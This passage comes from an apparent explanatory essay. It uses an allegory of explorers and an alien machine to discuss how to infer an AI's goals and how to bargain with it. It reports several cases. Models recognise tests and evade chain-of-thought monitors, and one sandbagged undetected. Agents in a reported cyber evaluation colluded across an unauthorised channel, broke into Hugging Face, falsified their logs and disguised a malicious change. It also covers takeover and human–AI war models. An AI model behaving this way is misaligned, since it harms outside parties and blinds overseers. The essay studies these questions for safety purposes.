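The value of a pass depends on the gap between the two pass rates. A cruder test that passes 80 per cent of benign machines and 40 per cent of concealing ones would raise the probability that the machine is benign to 67 per cent, rather than 51 per cent, even though it wrongly fails one benign machine in five. The explorers should therefore look for evidence that the machine cannot easily control.

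### Reading internal states

The machine can probably control its behavior in front of visitors more easily than its internal states. If it is planning a tower, something inside it presumably represents the tower. Researchers look for such representations in neural networks by training probes, which are small separate programs that predict a fact about the situation from the network's activations. Activations are the numbers the network's units produce as it works. If a probe predicts accurately on new cases, the activations carry information about that fact.

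In the study where a useless key distracted GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests. The model saw a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move less often as the grids became larger and more crowded. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as drifting to the right.

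Behaviour alone could not show whether a wrong move came from a lack of effort or from a mistake about where things were. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict what each square contained: the model's own position, the goal, a wall or open floor. It identified roughly 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 76 per cent on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler probe that could pick up only linear patterns identified 39 per cent correctly on the same grids. The recovered map marked several squares around the goal as the goal and showed the walls poorly, but the probe's best guess for the goal was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids.

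The researchers then checked the model's moves against this map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent were right on the recovered map. A model that moves away from the goal may still be pursuing it if it is heading for where it believes the goal is. Some of these matches must be luck, since only four moves are possible. Of all the moves, about 87 per cent were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the recovered map. Mistaken beliefs therefore probably explain some of the errors, but 58 per cent may overstate their share.

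A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. Using activations from just after the model had reasoned in writing, it got the first move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before the reasoning and 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted longer sequences better from activations before the reasoning, getting all of the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. This is far from reading a plan reliably, but it shows that some information about a plan is available before the agent acts on it.

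A probe can find information that the system doesn't use. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations the probe had read with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. If the model used those activations to choose its moves, the moves should have changed. Replacing them in a single layer had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain other places in the text. Similarly, the explorers might learn to tell from the hum of a cable how many cranes were working, even though the hum doesn't control the cranes.

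Finding a goal that the researchers did not already know would be a further step, since Arghal and colleagues had told the model where to go. Their probe found the location of the goal square, but this does not show that the model wanted to reach it, because a model ordered to avoid the square would also need its location. The problem Armstrong and Mindermann described also applies to a system's internals, because an observer who finds a representation of towers must still find out whether the machine is trying to build or prevent them. Arghal and colleagues' model also had no reason to hide anything, so the study cannot show how well probes work on a system that does.

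The explorers might be able to use the machine's internal states without identifying its goal. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites studies that found signs in models' activations of whether a model took its situation to be a test. Some changed the models' safety-related behaviour by altering those signs. If the explorers could make the machine mistake a test for the real thing, its chance of passing might fall from 95 per cent towards 20, and a pass would again be useful evidence. They would still need to check that they had changed only what the machine believed about the test, because an intervention can easily change more than the experimenter intended, as Ward and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 show.

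### Concepts that the observers lack

Arghal and colleagues could train a probe because they had drawn the grids and knew what was in every square. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that probing for goals assumes researchers can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to look for them. Probing also depends on what the internal states mean. Researchers who want a general probe for goal-directedness collect systems they already regard as pursuing goals and hope the probe will work on others, but the explorers have a single machine of a kind nobody has seen before.

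The explorers could begin with facts they can check, such as the height of a tower or whether the crawler has reached A. A probe trained on these might reveal some of what the machine believes about the plain. Its goal is harder to detect, because to train a probe for wanting towers, the explorers would need to know in which examples the machine wants towers and in which it wants something else, and they don't.

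A probe can also output only the labels it was trained on. Suppose the explorers somehow trained one to classify the machine's goal as towers, dishes or domes, but the machine wants a certain relation between the shadows on the plain and the tides in the rock beneath it. Humans have no word for this relation. The probe would still output one of those three labels, perhaps with high confidence.

Alternatively, the explorers could start without labels. They could look for patterns that recur in the machine's states, find out what triggers each one, and see what changes when they suppress it. A pattern that appeared whenever a shadow crossed a certain line would be a clue to a concept they had never considered, but only if they noticed the shadow. If Minsky is right that all intelligent problem-solvers need ideas such as number and cause, the explorers can expect to recognise some of what they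 find, though they would probably learn more about how the machine plans than about its goals.

One explorer could also build a small machine with a secret goal and see whether the others can find it. This would be a good way to rule out methods that don't work. But the goal would be one a human had thought of, so a method that found it nine times out of ten might do much worse on the vast intelligence.

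### Asking the entity

The explorers could ask the machine what it wants. Its answer would be good evidence if it understood the question, knew its own goals and told the truth.

Davidson discussed the problem of understanding, and even a shared language might not have a word for what the machine wants. The explorers also cannot assume that the machine knows what it wants. A system may reliably serve a goal without having any part that can describe that goal. If asked, it might sincerely give the explanation that seems most plausible to it, much as an outsider would, and be wrong.

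If the machine understands the question and knows its own goals, it would say that it means no harm whether it was benign or malign and concealing its aims, so this answer barely changes the odds. An admission of harmful aims is more informative. Suppose a malign machine would admit its aim one time in 20, and a benign machine would make the same statement by mistake one time in 1,000. If the machine was equally likely to be benign or malign beforehand, an admission would make it 98 per cent likely to be malign.

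The explorers can also ask about things they can check, such as how many towers stand beyond the ridge. Correct answers would show that the machine understands the questions and can tell the truth. But it could still be lying about its goals, because a competent liar would also answer accurately when the explorers could catch a lie.

If the machine runs many copies of the same program, the explorers could question them separately. Copies that invent details may contradict one another. But copies that share a goal and reason in the same way might arrive at the same lie independently, and they might be able to communicate without the explorers knowing.

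### Whether a model can recognise a test

A system can hide its goals by behaving well only when it thinks it is being tested, but it first has to tell a test from ordinary use. Li and colleagues measured how well current language models can make this distinction. They gave each model records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked it yes-or-no questions about where each record came from. A record's score was the share of answers that identified it as a test.

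Each model's result is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, so models released since may well do better.

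Part of this ability may come from recognising a model's writing style. When six models judged real sessions written by one another, all of them thought those by Claude Opus 4.5 looked most like real use. Which model had written a session accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in the scores, when it should have accounted for none. If a benchmark takes its real conversations from one family of models and its tests from another, it could therefore partly measure how well a model recognises style. Li and colleagues correct for this, and they choose the questions separately for each model because questions that work well with one can be nearly useless with another.

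The method relies on the models answering honestly. A model that wanted to hide its ability could deliberately give wrong answers, so a low score is not reassuring when a model may be concealing something, which is the case that matters most. The benchmark also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. While working, a model might never consider whether it is being tested, or might consider it and behave the same way regardless.

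Models sometimes say that they might be being tested. In 2024, during a test of whether it could find a sentence in a long text, Claude 3 Opus speculated that the sentence had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. These figures are lower limits on how often models recognise tests. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of them.

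We can add test recognition to the explorers' calculation. Suppose a malign machine recognises a test with probability $d$ and always passes when it does, but otherwise passes only 20 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing is

$$d+0.20\,(1-d)$$

If $d$ is 0.8, the machine passes 84 per cent of the time, and a pass raises the probability that it is benign from 50 to only 54 per cent. If the explorers make their tests realistic enough to lower $d$ to 0.5, a pass raises that probability to 62 per cent. Moderately realistic tests therefore recover only part of the evidence lost to concealment.

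Recognising a test can also make a system behave worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it realises its actions there have no consequences. If a machine took the explorers' supplies because it knew the crates were empty, it would fail the test, but the explorers would not learn what it would do with full ones.

### Recorded reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. It can be better evidence than a model's answers to questions because the model uses it to do the task. On a hard problem, a model that omitted its real plan from the text might be unable to carry out that plan.

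A model's chain of thought can also leave out things that affected its choice, even if the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring the chain of thought valuable but "fragile". A year later, OpenAI had evidence that this monitoring was becoming less reliable.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught and sometimes get past the monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Monitoring worked significantly less well than with Sol across most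 output lengths, according to the model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they are evidence that Astra can conceal its reasoning, but not that it wants to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides a second meaning in ordinary-looking text, which it takes to suggest that the risk is largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

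The lower number of flags is harder to interpret because Astra is also harder to monitor. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor that raises no false alarms catches 80 per cent of these cases, giving 8 flags. The number would fall to 4 if the model misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught only 40 per cent. Nothing OpenAI reports implies that detection fell by half, and its monitoring covers the model's actions as well as its reasoning. But the number of flags alone can't show whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitor missed more. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

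The explorers would be lucky to have a chain of thought to read. Language models usually reason in a human language, but if the machine keeps a record of its reasoning, the explorers would have to translate it, and they wouldn't know whether the machine used it to think or wrote it for visitors.

### Inferring a motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be interested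 mainly in how the automated scorer worked, although many people would guess that they were after the answers to their test.

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning. To study motive, they used AI systems to label the reasons that 100 agents who joined during the busiest hour gave in their reasoning. An agent could have several reasons.

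| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost as many agents were interested in solutions as in the scorer, so these counts don't show which motive was stronger. When the AI systems picked one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR cautions that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could also want those records to learn about the scorer.

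The circumstances make METR's conclusion more convincing than the labels do. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because their target software could not be broken into in the required way. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce the answers the scorer required. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. An agent with that belief had little use for more answers, but could benefit greatly from knowing how the scorer judged its work.

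As far as METR understands, this belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up any such check and the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. An observer who knew this and assumed that the agents knew it too would have been baffled by their interest in the scorer, and might have attributed a completely different goal to them. The explorers have the same difficulty with the crawler, but in the agents' case the recorded reasoning showed what they believed.

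There is also some reason to trust that reasoning. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, but they seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents had not learned to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning. The agents also wrote things that a careful deceiver would have left out. One recognised that the attack went beyond its task and continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

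In the cases METR saw, agents that planned to alter their records wanted to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. This second finding is less secure, because an agent hiding from people might also have kept that aim out of its reasoning, so the evidence would look roughly the same either way. Some deception was aimed at outsiders, as when one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics.

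METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. About 7 per cent of the agents' records contained entries the agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. Most of the records were also missing a little of the agent's activity. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse it, and they didn't have time to check the motive labels in detail.

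The AI analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For instance, its account of the false "diagnostics" label did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them. The same analyst labelled all 100 agents, so if it tended to see an interest in the scorer where there was none, it would have repeated that mistake across many agents and inflated the figure of 97. The agents' false belief about the scorer is better supported, because they discussed it at length in their messages and built large joint projects around it.

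Even if METR is right about the scorer, information about it was an instrumental goal. Some agents gave up their chance of a passing score on their own task, which would be the obvious final goal. They ran experiments likely to ruin their own work, or arranged for others to receive information about the scorer after their own run had ended. Many wrote that they wanted to help their peers or the "collective". Some also believed that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer too early, so they had little to lose by helping others. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, so they may have been following a habit or taking other agents' requests as instructions.

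Researchers might separate these explanations by putting an agent in the same position, assuring it that it could still pass, and seeing whether it would give up its own score for the others. METR could not try this with the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR and OpenAI had also agreed on a scope that excluded how that model had come to behave this way in training and whether its agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

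## Deciding how to deal with an entity whose goals are unknown

The explorers may have to act before they can learn what the machine wants by testing or inspecting it. Their ship is short of power, and the only energy source within reach is the field of hot rock that the machine already uses. They could offer to share the heat, fight for it or go without. The best choice depends on how the machine would respond, which depends on goals they don't know.

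### Types and incomplete information

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. When the players don't know each other's goals, the analysis leads to an infinite regress. The explorers' best choice depends on what they think the machine wants, what they think it believes about their goals, what they think it believes about their beliefs, and so on.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) modelled uncertainty about other players' goals by giving each player a "type", which covers both what the player wants and what it believes about the others. Chance draws the types before the game starts. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the probabilities of the draw. In his example, two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Each firm can treat its rival as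 a mixture of possible rivals and choose the price with the highest expected profit.

If the explorers act first and the machine responds, they should choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_t P(t)\,u\big(a, r_t(a)\big)$$

where $t$ runs over the machine's possible types, $r_t(a)$ is what that type would do in response, and $u$ is the value of the result to the explorers. If both sides act at once, game theorists look for a Bayesian equilibrium, in which every type of every player does the best it can given what all the others do.

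The method works well for firms because each has seen many other firms, but the explorers have seen only one machine. To use the method, they need a list of the machine's possible types, and a goal that no human has thought of won't be on it. They also need a probability for each type, and if Norton is right about ignorance, they don't have any. The machine must know the same probabilities too. Harsanyi extends his theory to players whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other, but each player must still assign probabilities.

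Putting every conceivable type on the list causes a different problem. According to *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025), a game may then have no equilibrium, even if the players have only a few actions to choose from. The paper proves that equilibria exist in a wide class of games if the players' beliefs meet a further condition. Roughly, there must be one reference distribution, under which the players' types are independent, and every player must give zero probability to anything that has zero probability under it. The explorers can't check whether the machine's beliefs meet this condition.

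### Bargaining when one side's values are unknown

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. He imagines two people splitting $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

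In general, let the stake be 1 and let $x$ be side A's share. A would win a conflict with probability $p$, and the costs of fighting are $c_A$ and $c_B$. If neither side minds risk, both prefer a peaceful division to a conflict whenever

$$p - c_A \;<\; x \;<\; p + c_B$$

This range always exists if fighting costs anything and the sides agree about $p$. Fearon measures the costs relative to the stake, so the same damage counts for less to a side that cares more about the stake. An opponent that doesn't know how much that side cares therefore doesn't know where the range begins.

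Suppose the machine would win a conflict over the heat with probability 0.6, and both sides know this. Measure each side's damage from a conflict as a fraction of what the heat is worth to that side. The explorers would lose 0.1, so a conflict is worth $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$ to them. If the machine cares little about the heat, its damage would be 0.5, and it will accept a share as small as $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. If it cares greatly, the same damage is only 0.05, and it will fight if offered less than 0.55. The explorers make one offer, which the machine can take or refuse.

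| Share offered to the machine | Explorers' payoff if it cares little | Explorers' payoff if it cares greatly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 (it accepts) | 0.3 (it fights) |
| 0.55 | 0.45 (it accepts) | 0.45 (it accepts) |

An offer in between is never better, because a machine that cares little would have taken less and a machine that cares greatly would still fight. If $q$ is the probability that it cares little, the low offer is better for the explorers when

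$$0.9q + 0.3(1-q) > 0.45, \quad\text{that is, when } q > 0.25$$

At $q = 0.3$ the low offer is worth 0.48, slightly more than the high one, even though it carries a 70 per cent chance of conflict. Neither side has to be hostile or irrational. The explorers gamble because the reward for being right is large, and if they are wrong, they end up in a conflict that both sides would have avoided at a share of, say, 0.6. Fearon shows that when one side doesn't know the other's costs of war and its own are not too large, its best demand usually carries some risk of war, and larger demands carry more.

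The threshold depends on how bad a conflict would be. If it is worth $w$ to the explorers, they should make the low offer only if $q$ is above

$$\frac{0.45 - w}{0.9 - w}$$

If they would probably all die and they value that at $w = -9$, they need to be more than 95 per cent sure that the machine cares little.

If they have no probability for $q$, two respectable rules lead to different choices. The first is to choose the offer whose worst result is least bad. That is the high offer, which guarantees 0.45, while the low offer guarantees only 0.3. The second is to keep the largest possible regret small. The high offer could leave them 0.45 worse off than the other offer would have, and the low offer only 0.15, so this rule favors the low offer. But with $w = -9$, both rules favor the high offer. Ignorance of the machine's values therefore matters less to the decision when a conflict would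 be a disaster, at least if those two types are the only ones.

Asking the machine how much it cares wouldn't help, since a machine of either type would get a better offer by claiming to care a lot. Fearon proves that, in a model of this kind, announcements that have no direct effect on either side's payoffs don't change the risk of war, except when the side making the demand chooses at random. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and German leaders dismissed the warning as bluster.

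An action that harms the player taking it is better evidence of how much that player cares, if a player that cared less would not be willing to take it. The machine could pull down some of its own towers to show how much it wants the heat. But once the explorers believed it, they would have no reason to offer more than the 0.55 it could expect from fighting anyway, so it would have lost the towers without gaining anything. States often signal their resolve by running a real risk of war, and sometimes war follows.

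Baliga and Sjöström (2024) report in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have private information about the balance of power, even if they can write enforceable contracts.

### War between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with human ones. He argues, without needing to specify those goals, that the usual causes of war would be especially strong in such a conflict.

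One is disagreement about who would win. A machine's test scores don't translate into chances of victory, there has never been a war of this kind, and nobody knows how well weapons designed for use against humans would work against software. Suppose the explorers expect to win with probability 0.7, the machine expects to win with probability 0.8, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. They would then demand shares of at least 0.6 and 0.7, and no division can satisfy both because these add up to more than the whole. Fearon follows Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so the two sides could in principle settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. Goldstein doubts that this would work between humans and AIs, because they might draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

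A shift in power can also cause conflict. Suppose the machine is adding to its defences, so the explorers would win a conflict with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.1 next year. The heat is worth 1 in each year, a conflict now would settle both years, and each side loses 0.2 in any conflict. Fighting now is worth $0.7 \times 2 - 0.2 = 1.2$ to the explorers and 0.4 to the machine. Both would do better if the explorers got 0.65 of the heat each year, for a total of 1.3 for them and 0.7 for the machine. But next year the explorers would have nothing to gain from fighting, so the machine could take everything. If they wait, the most they can count on is all of this year's heat, which is worth 1. They attack because fighting now is worth 1.2.

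Neither side in this example is uncertain about anything, including the machine's goals, but the explorers could still attack because nothing binds the machine to the bargain. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power quickly and sometimes suddenly, which makes the problem worse. Some bargains would also shift power themselves. An AI that agreed to have an off-switch, for example, would be weaker in every later negotiation.

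He also thinks a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. In his example, two enemies each choose between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. If $r$ is the probability that the enemy holds back, holding back is better when

$$0.4r > 0.3r + 0.1(1-r), \quad\text{that is, when } r > 0.5$$

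Human enemies have often reached this much trust by relying on obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These limits work because both sides have something to lose by crossing them. An AI may have no territory or civilians of its own, so it may have less to lose.

Goldstein suggests making war less likely by measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and creating similarities between AI systems and humans, perhaps by giving AI systems their own territory. Several would need the AI's cooperation, or would have to be taken before it was strong enough to refuse.

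### Legal rights that make trade possible

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a legal change that would work for a wide range of AI goals. Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from the company's, and the AI has a strong incentive to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

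Threatening to punish the AI adds little deterrence, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. They also don't think a right not to be switched off would solve the problem, because humans couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI systems became more capable, and because such a right benefits one side only at the other's expense.

One proposal is to give the entity rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which the law already gives to corporations. These rights would allow billions of small trades between humans and the entity, such as computing power for a cancer cure. Each trade would leave both sides better off, and a side that destroyed the other would lose all future trades. The rights would not make a promise never to destroy each other enforceable, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

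Some invented payoffs show what trade does to the game. Say that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim 0. Attacking is always better. Now let trade add $T$ to each side's payoff if both keep the peace. If $r$ is the probability that the other side keeps the peace, doing the same is better when

$$(3+T)\,r > 4r + (1-r), \quad\text{that is, when } r > \frac{1}{T}$$

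With $T = 2$, each side needs to think peace more likely than not, while with $T = 10$, a probability of peace just over 10 per cent is enough. But if each side is certain that the other will attack, both attack, however large $T$ is. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but each side still needs some reason to expect it from the other.

Small repeated exchanges can work without courts, and the moon has none. Herodotus describes Carthaginian merchants who traded with a people whose language they apparently didn't share. The merchants left their goods on a beach and went back to their ships. The local people put down some gold and withdrew. If the merchants thought it was enough, they took it and sailed away, and if not, they waited for more. The explorers could likewise leave a load of ore on the plain and see whether the machine leaves them some heat. Cheating would gain the machine one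 load of ore and end the trade. The explorers would learn that it wanted the ore without needing to know why.

### Paying an AI to reveal its goals

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) applies the same idea to AI systems that secretly work against their developers. It suggests that deals with these systems could help prevent takeover attempts by later, more dangerous ones. Buck Shlegeris (2025), one of its authors, summarises the proposal in *Linkpost* as paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. An AI powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't accept, but a weaker one might have no better option.

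Whether a deal is attractive depends on the AI's goal as well as its strength. Let $t$ be its chance of taking over if it refuses, $f$ the share of resources on offer, and $b$ the probability that the humans keep their promise. Put the value of controlling everything at 1, and assume that the AI gets nothing if a takeover fails or the humans break their word. It should accept when

$$b\,u(f) > t$$

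where $u(f)$ is the value to the AI of the share $f$. Take $b = 0.5$. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, and has a 1 per cent chance of taking over, needs an offer of more than 2 per cent of everything. If its chance is 60 per cent, no offer is large enough. An AI that wants only 400 towers can get all it wants from a tiny share, so a small offer would persuade it even if its chance of taking over were 40 per cent. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* makes this point about AIs whose goals need only limited resources, or for which extra resources matter less and less. Buying them off would cost almost nothing compared with what is at stake, so it would be a waste not to try.

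The weak part of such a deal is $b$. An AI that reveals itself has given up its best protection, and the humans could then retrain it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests choosing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, instead of making long-term human promises more believable. This helps more with an AI that wants something now than with one that cares about the distant future. Payment also gives an AI a reason to claim that it is working against someone when it isn't.

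In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't when bargaining with each other, for example by letting each other inspect their code. The explorers can't read the machine's code, so they couldn't verify a promise that another machine would find convincing.

### When there is nothing to exchange

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side's losses from a conflict fall towards zero, and he says strategic models don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war* thinks this large gap is the case to worry about, because learning to bargain would do little to help ants survive among humans.

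In the bargaining model, a machine that is certain to win without any losses accepts nothing less than the whole stake. Trade might still protect the explorers. Salib and Goldstein point out that people can have something to offer even if an AI is better at everything. Suppose that in a day the machine can lay 1,000 blocks or clean 100 lenses, while the explorers can lay one block or clean one lens. In the time it takes to clean a lens, the machine could lay ten blocks, but the explorers could lay only one. If the explorers clean a lens for the machine and it lays five blocks for them in return, both gain.

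The machine gains five blocks a day, or half a per cent of what it could lay. If the ground under the explorers' camp is worth more to it than that, it has a reason to remove them. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from an exchange, but the stronger side might still gain more by taking everything.

The terms of a bargain are also hard to write when the other party is much more intelligent. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve ants and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ant colonies to spear them. The ants could never have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer is writing about instructions to a superintelligent AI, but a contract has the same weakness. The explorers could ask the machine not to damage their ship,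 air or bodies, and it might still ruin them in a way they had no words to exclude.

Some goals leave nothing to exchange, even between equals. If the machine wants the plain to be free of other beings, the explorers can only leave. If it wants every square metre of the plain in one pattern, it may be unable to accept half. Fearon doubts that disputes between states are often indivisible, since states can add payments or draw lots. The explorers and the machine could also draw lots for the whole plain and avoid the damage of fighting, provided that the loser would respect the result.

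### The dark forest

Some people conclude that, because bargaining is so uncertain, it is safer to strike first. The best-known version of this argument comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which the universe is silent because every civilisation is hiding. The argument assumes that survival is a civilisation's primary need and that civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter stays the same. It adds that civilisations can't verify each other's intentions across interstellar distances, and that a primitive one may suddenly overtake its neighbours in technology. It concludes that a civilisation should stay quiet and immediately destroy any other it discovers.

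Fearon discusses a similar problem between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeating the game doesn't help, because the one who gets shot isn't there for the next round. He shows that no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first is greater than the combined costs of war. If $p_f$ is A's chance of winning when it attacks and $p_s$ its chance when the other side attacks, this happens when

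$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B$$

If the attacker wins 95 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.9, and peace would hold only if the costs were enormous. If the attacker wins 55 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.1, and moderate costs are enough.

The dark forest argument therefore needs a first strike that is cheap and almost always decisive, and this is a doubtful assumption. A civilisation that has spread to several planets may survive a strike and look for whoever launched it. The strike may also show third parties where the attacker lives. If failure means destruction, and waiting means destruction only if the other civilisation is hostile, striking is safer only when

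$$h > 1 - s$$

where $h$ is the probability of hostility and $s$ the probability that the strike succeeds. Even with $s = 0.9$, the other side must be more than 10 per cent likely to be hostile, before counting the danger from witnesses. The assumption about sudden technological progress also works against the attacker. If a primitive civilisation can overtake its neighbours in a few centuries, it may do so while the weapon is still on its way.

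The other premises are no stronger. Survival is useful for most goals, but that doesn't make it worth a war, and a civilisation that wants 400 towers doesn't need its neighbour's matter. There is also some evidence against the conclusion. Oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere has been a visible sign of life for about two billion years, and nobody has destroyed the planet. This is evidence against nearby civilisations that attack any sign of life, but not against ones that wait for radio signals.

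The decision is easier for the explorers because they have no weapon that could destroy a machine the size of a mountain range. Attacking it would give it a reason to fight that it might not otherwise have.

### Gentleness without naivety

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), Joe Carlsmith considers what attitude to take towards minds unlike ours. He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent many summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and treated them as friends until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith takes this warning seriously, because an artificial mind could be far more alien than a bear, and loving it doesn't make it safe. But he doesn't want people to assume out of fear that they already know what such a mind is. It may be able to suffer, in which case humans could wrong it as well as be harmed by it.

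*Being nicer than Clippy*, a later essay in the same series, argues that human ethics already includes ways of living with people whose values we don't share, such as tolerance, compromise and respect for boundaries. Someone who will live in peace only with those who share their values has given up these practices, and so resembles the paperclip maximiser more closely.

Treadwell's mistake was to assume that being gentle would protect him. The explorers can be careful with the machine and still keep their ship ready to leave. For instance, they could avoid blocking its collectors and land well away from its towers. They lose little by taking these precautions if the machine feels nothing, and the precautions could matter a great deal if it does. The precautions also make a machine that cares only about its collectors less likely to treat the explorers as a threat.

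Treating the machine gently can put the explorers at risk, because drilling into it might show whether it is dangerous. But drilling might also be like cutting into a living brain. Carlsmith's argument gives the explorers a reason to try less destructive methods first. It doesn't establish how much risk to their own lives they should accept for the sake of something that may not be able to suffer.

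### Cooperation without contact

Some philosophers think that we have reasons to cooperate even with agents we will never meet. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts from the possibility that the universe, or a collection of universes, is large enough to contain many agents who reason about decisions much as we do.

Suppose you are playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself in another room. You can't influence the copy's choice, but it will almost certainly match yours, so if you cooperate, you should expect the copy to cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in the 1980s. Oesterheld extends it to distant agents with different values. If the explorers decide to take such agents' values into account, their decision is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are taking the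 explorers' values into account.

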